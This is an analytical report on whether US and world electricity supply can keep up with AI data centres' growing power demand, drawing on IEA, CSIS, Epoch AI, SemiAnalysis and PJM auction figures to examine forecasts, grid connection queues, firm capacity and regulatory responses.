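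Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, and the IEA expects them to account for nearly half through 2030. Their electricity use is forecast to rise by about 200 TWh over those five years, to 426 TWh. If that rise is nearly half of the national increase, data centres will use 9–10% of US electricity in 2030.

Data centres' share of growth in electricity demand depends heavily on how fast other demand is growing. The IEA expects them to provide more than half of demand growth in Japan to 2030 but at most a fifth in Malaysia, although Malaysia is one of the busiest markets for new sites in South-East Asia. This is probably because Malaysian homes and factories are also using much more power each year. In rich countries, electricity demand had stagnated for 15 years before it began to pick up, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow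 strongly through 2030*. American data centres would account for a smaller share of growth if the rest of the country's demand were rising as fast as Asia's.

Data centres account for half of the growth in American electricity demand partly because total growth has been low, at about 2% in 2025. Even 2% may be difficult for utilities that have not had to expand for years, since they have fewer projects under way and less recent experience of building them.

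Where data centres cluster, they use a much larger share of electricity than they do worldwide, as much as 20% to 30% in a state, region or metropolitan area, according to Spencer and Singh. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak demand. Many of those projects may never be built, but the grid operator still temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. Ireland, whose data centres are mostly around Dublin, increasingly requires large new users to locate beside generating capacity.

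Data centres can take a much larger share of electricity in a single county than they do worldwide. According to the IEA, a 100-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. In a Virginia county with 100,000 households, one 100-megawatt site would use as much electricity as all the homes combined. Nearly all the projects planned in northern Virginia are inside or next to the existing cluster, so the new demand will fall mainly on counties where data centres' share of electricity use is already high.

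### If demand kept doubling

The present shares would not stay small for long if AI's power capacity went on doubling every year. Starting from Epoch AI's count of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, the number of years needed to reach any level is:

years = log₂(level ÷ 30 GW)

The world consumes 28,600 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 3,300 GW. That is 110 times the starting capacity, or 6.8 doublings, so AI would pass today's world electricity consumption in the autumn of 2032. Total energy supply averages about 19,000 GW, 633 times the starting capacity. AI would pass that after 9.3 years, in the spring of 2035.

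The starting figure hardly matters. Halving the 30 GW, to allow for a lower average draw, delays both dates by only one year. The growth rate matters far more, as the same calculation shows with slower growth:

| Growth per year | Years to pass today's electricity supply | Years to pass today's total energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 50%, the growth in AI-focused data centres' use in 2025 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
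| 25%, roughly the IEA's forecast for them to 2030 | 21 | 29 |

Annual doubling would become difficult to supply long before 2032, because power plants would have to keep up with each year's addition. AI capacity would reach 120 GW at the end of 2027 and grow by another 120 GW during 2028. At full power, the sites added in 2028 would use about 1,050 TWh a year. That is almost all of the 1,100 TWh by which world demand is expected to grow annually, leaving little for new factories, air conditioners or cars. With a more realistic average draw, this would happen a year later.

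The cost would also be prohibitive. At today's price of at least $40 billion per gigawatt, 3,300 GW of AI data centres would cost more than $130 trillion. Spencer and Singh put total investment in the world's energy sector at around $18 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The shortage of memory chips will probably break the pattern even sooner, in 2027.

AI's power demand therefore cannot double every year for another decade with anything like today's energy system. This calculation can't be used to predict when the growth will slow, or whether the cause will be a lack of electricity, chips, money or customers. It also isn't evidence against any particular forecast for 2030, since none of them requires the doubling to last that long. A demand of 100 GW is 3% of the world's average electricity use, whether or not demand keeps doubling afterwards.

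Extrapolating recent growth rates gives equally absurd results for supply. Solar output grew by 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would exceed all of today's electricity generation in a little over nine years. The IEA expects it to grow by only 22% in 2026, adding about 600 TWh, the same amount as in 2025. A forecast that extrapolates demand exponentially and supply linearly will show a shortage, mostly because of that choice.

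### What share prices indicate

Share prices offer a different kind of evidence about AI's importance to the energy sector, because investors have money at stake. Spencer and Singh compared the daily share price movements of AI companies with those of ten groups of energy companies from January 2018 to January 2026, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If investors had come to regard energy companies as part of the AI business, their share prices should have moved more closely with those of AI companies after the launch. Spencer and Singh allowed for changes in American energy policy over the period.

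The link showed no statistically significant change for most of the groups, including American utilities. It strengthened most for American nuclear companies and for manufacturers of large gas turbines and grid equipment. Between December 2022 and January 2026, the value of utilities rose by about 38% in the main data-centre regions and by 17% elsewhere, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by more than 70%. The IEA concluded that AI demand was "simply too small" to lift the energy sector as a whole.

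The study's conclusion about profits is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that a given region will have enough power. Regulators limit what many American utilities can earn, so a utility could sell much more electricity to data centres without its share price following Nvidia's. Electrification and government policy also affect the companies that did well, and the study does not attribute their gains to AI alone.

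Supplying data centres with power will take between $0.5 trillion and $1 trillion by 2030, or 3% to 6% of expected investment in energy. This is larger than data centres' share of consumption because a fast-growing user needs new equipment, but it is still a small part of the energy industry's business. The same amount can be decisive for a turbine manufacturer with a few dozen large customers.

### Energy demand from AI-driven economic growth

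AI could also raise energy demand outside data centres. If it makes workers more productive, people will have more to spend, and some of that spending will go on travel, larger homes and manufactured goods. This could add more to energy demand than the computers that run AI.

The estimate in Spencer and Singh builds on modelling by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OECD economists used experiments measuring how much AI speeds up particular tasks, such as writing or programming, to estimate the productivity gain in each sector of each country's economy. They then traced how the gains would spread through trade, and found that AI could make the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. IEA analysts put this extra income into their models of energy use and found that energy demand would be 0.9% to 2.6% higher, or 6 to 19 EJ. The low end is about what the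 United Kingdom uses now, and the high end is about what Japan uses.

The summary of the same report gives the increase in energy demand as 1% to 4%, and the IEA's website repeats that range. The summary may contain an error, because 1% to 4% matches the rounded range for economic output, 1.3% to 3.8%. The chapter's range for energy demand, 0.9% to 2.6%, is safer to quote.

Each extra 1% of output adds only about 0.7% to energy demand in these models. The gains go mainly to knowledge-based services, such as finance and software, and to rich countries, where people already have most of the cars and appliances they want. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has grown by a quarter. In the highest case, AI would stop the decline in those countries' total energy use but not cause a surge. In poorer countries, energy demand would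 grow by 16% by 2035 instead of 13%.

In the agency's cases for 2035, data centres themselves would use 3.4 to 5.9 EJ of electricity. The indirect effect could be larger than this, even if the heat lost in power plants is added to data centres' use. But AI could also save energy, for example by running industrial equipment more efficiently. The agency estimates that it could save over 13 EJ by 2035 if companies widely adopt existing applications, which few have done so far. It warns against adding these figures together, because the estimate of data centres' demand is based on much firmer evidence than the other two.

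The largest uncertainty is how much economic growth AI will bring. Spencer and Singh cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add a total of no more than 1.6% to output over ten years, and Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7%. If energy demand rises by 0.7% for each 1% of added output, the Goldman Sachs figure would raise it by about 5%, nearly twice the top of the agency's range.

Korinek and Suh explored a scenario in which AI matches human abilities in general and the economy grows by 18% a year, making it about five times as large after ten years. A ratio based on faster office work would then be a poor guide to energy use, particularly if the growth came from manufacturing, with AI-controlled robots building the factories. That growth could require far more energy than data centres are forecast to use.

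## The claim that the demand cannot be met

People who say that AI's demand for electricity cannot be met mean several different things. After a data centre disconnected from the PJM grid, making lights flicker from Washington to Chicago, the technology news site 404 Media wrote that it was "physically and economically impossible" to build power infrastructure fast enough for AI. That phrase combines claims about engineering, cost and time. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

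### What "cannot be met" can mean

The broadest claim is that AI's growth is outpacing the world's ability to generate power, as Riley writes in *AI’s Obstacle*, a trade-magazine article featuring an executive of the generator maker Rolls-Royce Power Systems. This is false for the world as a whole, since in 2025 alone, solar output grew by more than the total electricity use of all data centres. But Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses that the demand is very concentrated geographically, so a county in northern Virginia can run short of power even when world supply is ample.

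Another claim is that factories cannot make enough equipment. In the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's scenario of fast data-centre growth, the United States adds 16.4 GW of gas-fired capacity a year through 2035, according to T&D World's *Too Much Too Fast?*. It added only 4 GW a year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, turbine makers' order books already stretched past 2028, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The claim is therefore plausible for gas turbines over the next few years. It is much weaker for the 2030s, because American companies built more than 220 GW of capacity during the gas boom of 2001 to 2005, an average of more than 44 GW a year. Recent additions were probably low because utilities ordered few plants while demand was flat.

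Even where equipment exists, it may not be ready in time. Data centres in northern Virginia face waits of up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS, so some cannot get a grid connection by 2030. But a data centre can sometimes get power from another source while it waits. Elon Musk's company xAI also faced a long wait in Memphis, so it rented gas generators that can be moved by road. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

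Some people mean that the electricity would be too expensive, which depends on who pays. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) modelled which American power plants would run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. It found that existing data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average, and by much more near the main clusters. A company that has spent billions on chips can easily afford such an increase, but a household that struggles with its bills may not be able to.

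The public may also refuse permission. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported for Fortune that American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Engineers might have been able to supply electricity to all of those places, but developers will have to build elsewhere. The claim that demand cannot be met is not yet true for the country as a whole. CSIS cited data showing that 29 states were on course to more than double their data-centre capacity, although that forecast was made before the votes.

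A shortage of power would most likely make new data centres open late or run with interruptions, rather than cause blackouts. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that utilities don't generally connect customers they cannot serve reliably. A new data centre may instead wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

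### The argument in four premises

For AI companies, the most serious version of the claim is the one about time. It has four premises:

1. AI data centres will want a certain amount of power by a certain date.
2. The grid cannot supply that much by then.
3. No other source can fill the gap in time.
4. AI companies will not adapt by paying more, moving their computing or reducing their load when the grid is short.

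If all of these are true, a lack of electricity will hold back AI's growth. But the alternatives to the grid could together cover a shortfall even if none could cover it alone. People who defend the argument often dismiss them one at a time, objecting that gas turbines have sold out, solar panels produce nothing at night, and new reactors will come too late. Even if each objection is correct, the combination may be enough. Suppose the grid falls 30 GW short (an invented figure). The shortfall is covered if on-site gas plants supply 15 GW, solar panels with batteries supply 5 GW, and companies can pause 10 GW of computing at the worst times.

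The argument also assumes that electricity will run short before anything else does. If companies cannot get enough memory chips or money to reach the level in the first premise, they will never need the electricity that is supposedly unavailable.

### Two versions of the argument

Lao Mein (2024) made an early version of the case in *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. The post assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the data centre. If American data centres installed an average of five million H100s a year from 2024 to 2026, they would need another 30 GW. Since even a gas plant takes two or three years to build, construction of about 30 GW of power plants would have had to start in January 2024. That was six times the capacity due to open in 2025 and not far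 below the national record of about 40 GW in a year.

The post's demand forecast looks accurate so far. If the world's AI capacity doubles to about 60 GW in 2026, which the supply of memory allows, and half of it is in the United States, the country will have about 30 GW at the end of the year.

The post's treatment of supply is weaker. It compares the new demand with about 500 GW of generation, but that is the average output of American power plants, which is less than half of their capacity. A new data centre needs a new power plant only if the existing ones have no spare capacity when demand peaks. Lao Mein also left out every source except gas, arguing that the others take much longer to build. That is true of nuclear plants but not of solar farms, and developers installed a record 30 GW of solar power in 2024.

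The think tank CSIS concluded that the United States has effectively no spare generating capacity. The rated capacity of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth came from wind and solar farms, so CSIS counted only accredited capacity. It used PJM's percentages, such as 84% for coal and 13% for solar. At those rates, it takes about 65 GW of solar panels to replace 10 GW of coal plants. On this measure, American capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. Every new gigawatt of data centres would need a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region.

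CSIS admits that this adjustment is rough, because each grid operator uses its own percentages. The conclusion also assumes that data centres run at full power when demand peaks, so it depends on the fourth premise.

CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing and wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power even for the chips they already owned. It cited data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than 80 GW of data centres could open in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running all year would use only about 700 TWh, so the 80 GW figure may leave out cooling and electrical losses.

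OpenAI, which wants much more electricity, paid for the CSIS report. The report is nonetheless optimistic about the longer term, and describes the engineering problems as "not difficult". It notes that American electricity use grew by about 800 TWh between 1982 and 1991, while the power industry built 43 nuclear reactors. In its view, the country can build enough supply, but much of it will arrive later than AI companies want.

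### Growth rates of 19% and 2%

The insurance broker Howden found in November 2026 that power to American data centres had grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, and the capacity of the grid by only 2%, as Arshad reported. Growth was faster in 2025, when American data centres used about 22% more electricity than in 2024. But the gap between the growth rates of data centres and the grid does not by itself imply a shortage, because the grid's capacity is much larger than the data centres' demand.

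Howden estimates that data centres used about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. The table sets that year's capacity at 100 and extends both growth rates into later years.

| Year | Grid capacity | Data centres | Grid's growth that year | Data centres' growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 5 | – | – |
| 2026 | 102.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 110.4 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2031 | 112.6 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
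| 2035 | 121.9 | 28.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

In 2026 the grid grows by twice as much as data centres do. Data centres' yearly growth overtakes the grid's only in 2031, and their total growth since 2025 overtakes the grid's only in about 2035. The difference in growth rates is not new either. If data centres had grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2%, data centres would have taken only about 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000, so they could grow much faster than the grid for years without straining it.

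There could still be a shortage before 2031. Factories, homes and electric cars will use some of the new capacity, and if most of it is solar, only a small part will be firm, meaning available whenever it is needed. Anyone arguing that there will be a shortage therefore has to account for both firm capacity and demand from other users, as CSIS tried to do.

Howden also estimated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid in 2030, or roughly 110 GW, to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%. The firm itself considers this unlikely. Most of the 58% follows from the same two growth rates:

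1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.19)⁵ = 54%

The calculation assumes that data centres must not take more than 5% of the grid, but grids have no such inherent limit. If data centres had no power supply of their own, they would take about 11% in 2030.

The estimate also implies a very large total of about 190 GW, since 110 GW is 58% of that. The research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 194 GW, but not until 2035 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). CSIS's figure for 2030 was a little over 80 GW.

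### The reply from Epoch AI

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain took the opposite side in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. Seven months later, Ostrovsky wrote in Epoch AI's guide to energy use that American supply would "probably" keep up with data centres' demand.

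This conflicts with the CSIS report less than it seems to. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expected 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers were counting on. A country could keep up with demand over a decade and still have such delays, and someone who has to open a site in 2027 would reasonably call power a bottleneck.

Ostrovsky does not dispute the first premise. The 100 GW he projects for American AI data centres is close to the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. Other researchers are more doubtful about demand. McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that large users' requests for grid connections were nine times the demand in its main scenario for 2030. Forecasts are also unstable. BloombergNEF raised its figure for 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months.

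Inflated forecasts of electricity demand can be expensive. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of debt after relying on an inaccurate forecast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) calls this the largest public bond failure in US history.

The amount of electricity data centres use in future will not settle how much their owners wanted, because a shortage would reduce use. The IEA says that physical bottlenecks already limit how fast data centres can expand. If data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, as it forecasts, that could be all their owners wanted or all they could get. Better evidence would be the number of working chips that companies own but cannot switch on for lack of power, along with metered use at finished sites.

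Ostrovsky argues that American electricity generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, not because the grid couldn't grow. If customers had wanted more power than the industry could supply, prices should have risen, but they have been roughly level since the early 2000s after adjusting for inflation.

That is a good explanation of the past, but the industry may have lost some of its ability to build. Gramlich says that utilities "got out of practice" during about 25 years of slow growth. S&P Global reported that EPRI's researchers were unsure whether supply could meet the projected demand, because new power plants and transmission lines take a long time to build. PJM has 78 GW of committed data-centre demand and only 36 GW of generation in its pipeline, according to T&D World. The answer depends on how much firm capacity each region gains, net of plant closures, and on when new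 users get their connections. National totals are not enough to judge this, because Virginia could have a shortage while another region has a surplus.

Ostrovsky relies mainly on gas turbines that can be installed quickly, like those at xAI's site, for off-grid power, with a growing contribution from solar farms. Batteries help less, since they run down after a few hours. The xAI project is good evidence that one site can be powered quickly, but weak evidence that this can be done at a larger scale, because a 1 GW site would need about seven times as much equipment and many companies would be ordering it at once. The contribution of on-site power will depend on how soon manufacturers can deliver equipment, how much gas each site can get and how reliably data centres can run without the grid.

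The reply is strongest on whether AI companies will adapt. Energy costs them much less than hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. They may also be able to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky writes that data centres could free 76 GW of capacity by making cuts during peaks that total 0.25% of their annual electricity use, or about 22 hours a year at full power. He adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

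Companies can also divide a large training run between places with spare power. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, but a leading run could need 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how about a dozen distant sites could share such a run. Each site would process part of a batch of data, and the sites would combine their results before starting the next batch. Dividing the run would not reduce the total power needed, and Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try it.

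Contracts that let a utility interrupt a data centre's supply would show that its owner is willing to adapt. Stronger evidence would be records of how much power the sites gave up at the next peak in demand, for how many hours, and whether their owners then signed the same terms for their next sites.

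## Grid connections and reliable capacity

A grid may be unable to supply a new data centre because it lacks the lines and transformers to carry power to the site, or because it lacks the power plants to meet the extra demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. New lines do not make up for missing power plants, so a developer can wait years for a connection and then find that the region has no spare firm capacity.

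### A request for one gigawatt

Suppose a developer asks a utility to connect a 1 GW data centre. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the network and simulate the flow of power at peak demand. If the data centre would overload a line or transformer, they work out what to reinforce. In another study, they determine how to connect the site to the grid. After each study, the developer receives a cost estimate and decides whether to continue. If the developer accepts the final estimate, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building. The Works in Progress article *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes this sequence, which is much the same on every large American grid.

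Connection studies for large electricity users often take about nine months where grid operators have a set procedure, or longer when many requests arrive at once. Elsewhere, utilities arrange each study separately. Both points come from *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power grids.

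Construction takes longer than the studies, and much of that time is spent waiting for equipment. Large data centres need transformers to lower the voltage of the power they receive, and power plants need them to raise the voltage of the power they generate. Transformers for power plants now take nearly three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

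If the data centre's transformers take as long, the site will open four to five years after the request. New transmission lines can take longer, which probably explains some of the seven-year waits in northern Virginia. PJM reports that a gigawatt-scale data centre can be built within 12 to 18 months. A developer who started building on the day of the request could therefore wait about three years for grid power after finishing the halls.

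Utilities also delay connections they have promised. *US Grid Constraints*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a utility that promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpones it to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers are not available sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for being late, while developers increasingly have to post deposits or letters of credit, or promise to pay for new power plants whether or not they use the electricity.

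### The queues for power plants and large users

Data centres and power plants generally wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. A data centre's place in the queue for large users affects when it gets a connection, and the queue for power plants limits how soon new generation can supply it.

The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months to reach that point. Power plants therefore probably spent longer in studies and negotiations than in the construction that followed, unlike the data centre.

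Regulators chose a first-come, first-served queue in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity and they worried that utilities would favour their own plants. Joining cost very little, so developers submitted projects that had no customers, or submitted one project in several places to find the cheapest connection. They withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000, according to Works in Progress. Few data centres were asking for large connections in most of those years, so this figure mainly reflects power plants. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the stage when developers learn what the grid upgrades will cost.

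Each withdrawal can delay the projects behind it. Suppose the first plant in the queue needs a new line, and the study of the second plant assumes that the line will exist. If the first developer withdraws, nobody builds the line and engineers have to repeat the second study. The second plant may then have to pay for the line. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

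Many grid operators now study projects in groups that share the cost of major upgrades, so one withdrawal affects the others less. They also require developers to pay larger deposits, prove they have land, and disclose duplicate requests. The backlog has still grown, and every American grid has more generating capacity waiting for a connection than its customers use at peak.

The queue of large users seeking grid connections is just as long in Texas. Data centres alone accounted for 143.5 GW of requests in October 2025, and the total for all large users had passed 230 GW by January 2026. If they withdrew at the same rate as past applicants, about 64 GW would remain, or 70% of the state's record demand. The rate may well differ, since most past applicants were power plants, but even if most of the requested capacity were withdrawn, a lot of new demand would remain.

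Speculative requests also inflate the queue of power plants seeking grid connections, so an estimate that discounts requests from Texas data centres should also discount those from the plants that would supply them.

### Why a gigawatt of solar or batteries counts for less as more is added

A new plant adds less firm capacity than its rated power. To estimate how much less, planners simulate the grid in many kinds of weather, with and without the plant. The plant's effective load carrying capability, or ELCC, is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would have prevented the same shortages. PJM now uses a marginal version of this method, which credits every plant of a given type with what one more plant of that type would contribute.

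A hypothetical example shows why the credit for solar power falls as more panels are added. Suppose demand is 100 GW at 5 p.m. and 95 GW at 8 p.m., and panels produce half their rated power at 5 p.m. and nothing at 8 p.m. The first 10 GW of panels reduce the peak load on other plants from 100 GW to 95 GW, so they count as 5 GW of firm capacity. The next 10 GW add no firm capacity, because other plants must still supply 95 GW at 8 p.m.

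Batteries have a similar problem with duration. A 1 GW battery that can run for four hours stores 4 gigawatt-hours, enough to replace a 1 GW power plant during a four-hour shortage. Once a grid has many such batteries, they cover the short peaks, and the shortages that remain last longer. During an eight-hour shortage, the same battery can supply an average of only 0.5 GW.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think another four-hour battery would now add little reliable capacity to most American grids. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give additional solar panels essentially no credit for reliable capacity. PJM expects its winter peak demand to grow faster than its summer peak, and the winter peak comes around dawn, when panels produce very little.

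Coal and gas plants also lose part of their rating because they break down, and severe cold can stop many of them at once. On average across everything on its grid, PJM counts each rated megawatt as 0.772 accredited megawatts. In its July 2026 auction, gas plants made up 46% of the accredited capacity, nuclear plants 20% and coal plants 18%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Solar farms made up 1.4% and batteries 0.3%.

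### PJM's capacity shortfall

Whether a grid has room for another data centre depends on its headroom:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

PJM's auctions provide the figures for a worked example. In each auction, PJM pays power plants, and customers who agree to cut their use in emergencies, to be available in a future year that starts in June. For 2027/28, PJM forecast a peak of 164.6 GW. It also wanted a reserve margin of 20%, which it calculates would limit shortages to about one day in ten years. Both figures are in rated capacity, so the average credit of 0.772, given by Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, has to convert them before they can be compared with accredited supply:

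- Peak demand: 164.6 × 0.772 = 127.1 GW.
- Required reserves: 20% of 127.1 = 25.4 GW.
- Accredited supply: 145.8 GW, including capacity that some utilities arranged for themselves.
- Headroom: 145.8 − 127.1 − 25.4 = −6.7 GW.

PJM's official shortfall is 6.5 GW. The small difference comes from rounding and from about 0.1 GW of demand that customers had agreed to cut when prices are high. PJM reported that the auction had missed its target for the first time since it began in 2007.

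PJM held the next auction in July 2026 and fell slightly further short:

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164.6 GW | 166.0 GW |
| Accredited capacity required | 152.4 GW | 156.0 GW |
| Accredited capacity secured | 145.8 GW | 149.2 GW |
| Shortfall | 6.5 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Reserve margin in the auction (target 20%) | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Negative headroom means that PJM would run a greater risk of shortage than its standard allows, though in both years it would still have more capacity than it expects to need at the peak.

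Accredited supply rose by 3.4 GW between the two auctions, but new plants and upgrades to old ones contributed only 0.5 GW. Most of the rest came from higher credits and from existing capacity whose owners had not offered it before. The higher credits also account for about 2.3 GW of the 3.6 GW rise in the requirement, because PJM uses the same rate to convert demand into the requirement. Higher prices would not have closed the gap at short notice. When PJM reran the July auction without its price cap, using the offers owners had actually made, it secured only 77 MW more.

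The shortfall is much more sensitive to the demand forecast. In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4.4 GW, partly because it was vetting large users' requests more strictly, as Power Magazine reported. Without that cut, the July shortfall would have been about 11 GW. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies saw the revision as a sign of delays rather than weak demand, according to Utility Dive.

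PJM responded to the shortfall by planning an emergency purchase of about 6.8 GW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities then lowered their forecasts of large users' demand again, and the same bank's analysts concluded that PJM might need to buy as little as 0.63 GW. Revised forecasts alone could therefore remove nine-tenths of the shortfall.

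A smaller capacity shortfall in PJM would help households in the region, but it would be good news for AI companies only if the missing demand was speculative. If a data centre instead opens two years late because its transformers have not arrived, the shortfall shrinks while the company still has no power.

PJM intends to hold the emergency purchase in March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). It will first recalculate the amount to buy. The contracts can last up to 15 years, and their costs are allocated according to growth in large users' demand. The 2028/29 year begins about 13 months after the results, which is too little time to complete a gas plant unless its equipment has already been ordered.

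FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites an earlier PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. One utility in the region, AES Ohio, forecast 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. PJM executives warned of a shortfall of up to 60 GW over the next decade without unprecedented action to support new plants, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). Much of the earlier 6.5 GW figure depended on a forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about the 60 GW figure.

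### Headroom in the rest of the country

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that headroom across the United States was close to zero in mid-2026 and will turn negative by 2027. They track 40,000 generating units, use satellite images to judge when new plants will open, and apply the headroom formula to each region. By their count, the country adds barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, and they expect this to rise above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They forecast 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 alone, and factories and other users also need some of the new capacity.

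SemiAnalysis sells this research and offers its full model only to paying customers. Its figures for PJM match PJM's own, but outsiders cannot easily check the rest. The estimate also supports an argument that developers should build their own power plants, a market the firm covers for its subscribers. The firm admits that utilities often struggle to calculate their headroom and that skilled developers find capacity others have missed.

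The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids, identified 13 of 23 areas as facing capacity shortfalls over the next decade in its 2025 *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, according to the same SemiAnalysis report. The assessment makes it unlikely that PJM is an isolated case. It is weaker evidence for the 2027 date, because a shortfall within ten years could begin well after that.

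Even if a country has too little firm capacity overall, a developer who can choose among regions could still build a data centre in one with spare firm capacity and a short wait for a connection.

### Is the problem generation or delivery?

An article in Works in Progress argues instead that America has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Power companies build grids for a few hours of peak demand a year, so much of the equipment is idle most of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Many more plants are waiting to connect. On this view, whether the next plant can connect to the grid matters more than whether it runs on gas or sunlight.

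The argument is right about energy but does not show that there is enough firm capacity. A plant that is idle on a mild night in April may already be running at full output on a hot afternoon in July, when a data centre also needs power. The same article reports that PJM could not buy enough capacity and that the Texas grid operator expects a shortfall in summer 2028.

PJM disputes that its queue is still the bottleneck. About 57 GW of projects have completed PJM's studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. PJM blames local permits, scarce equipment and rising costs for the failure to build more of them. Since 2020, developers have cancelled signed agreements for about 24 GW of plants, including 13.5 GW of gas. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes to construction schedules between 2023 and 2025.

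PJM, which runs the queue and has an interest in defending it, says a plant due to open by June 2027 had probably joined the queue between 2015 and 2021, so the old delays helped cause the present shortage. In PJM's region, 54 GW of plants also closed between 2011 and 2023, while demand was flat and few people expected to need them. PJM now expects to process new requests in one to two years. Even if it does, a plant that applies in 2027 will still need several years for permits and construction, so faster processing will mostly help after 2030.

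The magazine proposes auctioning places in the queue. Grid operators would run small groups of quick studies throughout the year, and developers would bid to join them. Developers would bid less for doubtful projects because they know about problems that an official with a scoring system does not, such as hostile neighbours or protected birds nesting on the site. But capped capacity prices hold down the profits of reliable plants, so their owners might bid less than the plants are worth to the grid.

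PJM has adopted a fast track without bidding, which FERC has approved. For two years, PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for plants of at least 250 megawatts that can open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If all 20 places go to plants of the minimum size, the fast track will add 5 GW of rated capacity.

Another proposal would let power plants connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid, provided they shut down when the lines are full. Texas does this by default, which is largely why plants connect faster there than anywhere else in the country. Other American grids offer the option, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues ask for guaranteed service, because only plants with it qualify for firm capacity payments. Plants without guaranteed service would produce cheap electricity for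 most of the year but do little for PJM's shortfall, because it occurs in the same hours when they might have to switch off.

Data centres could also connect early if they accepted cuts to their power supply at peak times. That would help more, because a load that is switched off at the peak needs no new firm capacity. How much computing can stop, and for how long, is a separate question.

### What FERC has decided

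On 18 December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centres beside power plants and to offer three new kinds of grid service. The first is an interim service, which PJM can interrupt, for data centres waiting for grid upgrades. The other two let a data centre contract for a limited amount of grid power, one with a guarantee and one without. For example, a 1,000-megawatt data centre beside a 900-megawatt plant could contract for only 100 megawatts from the grid. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that such arrangements may avoid expensive upgrades and long delays.

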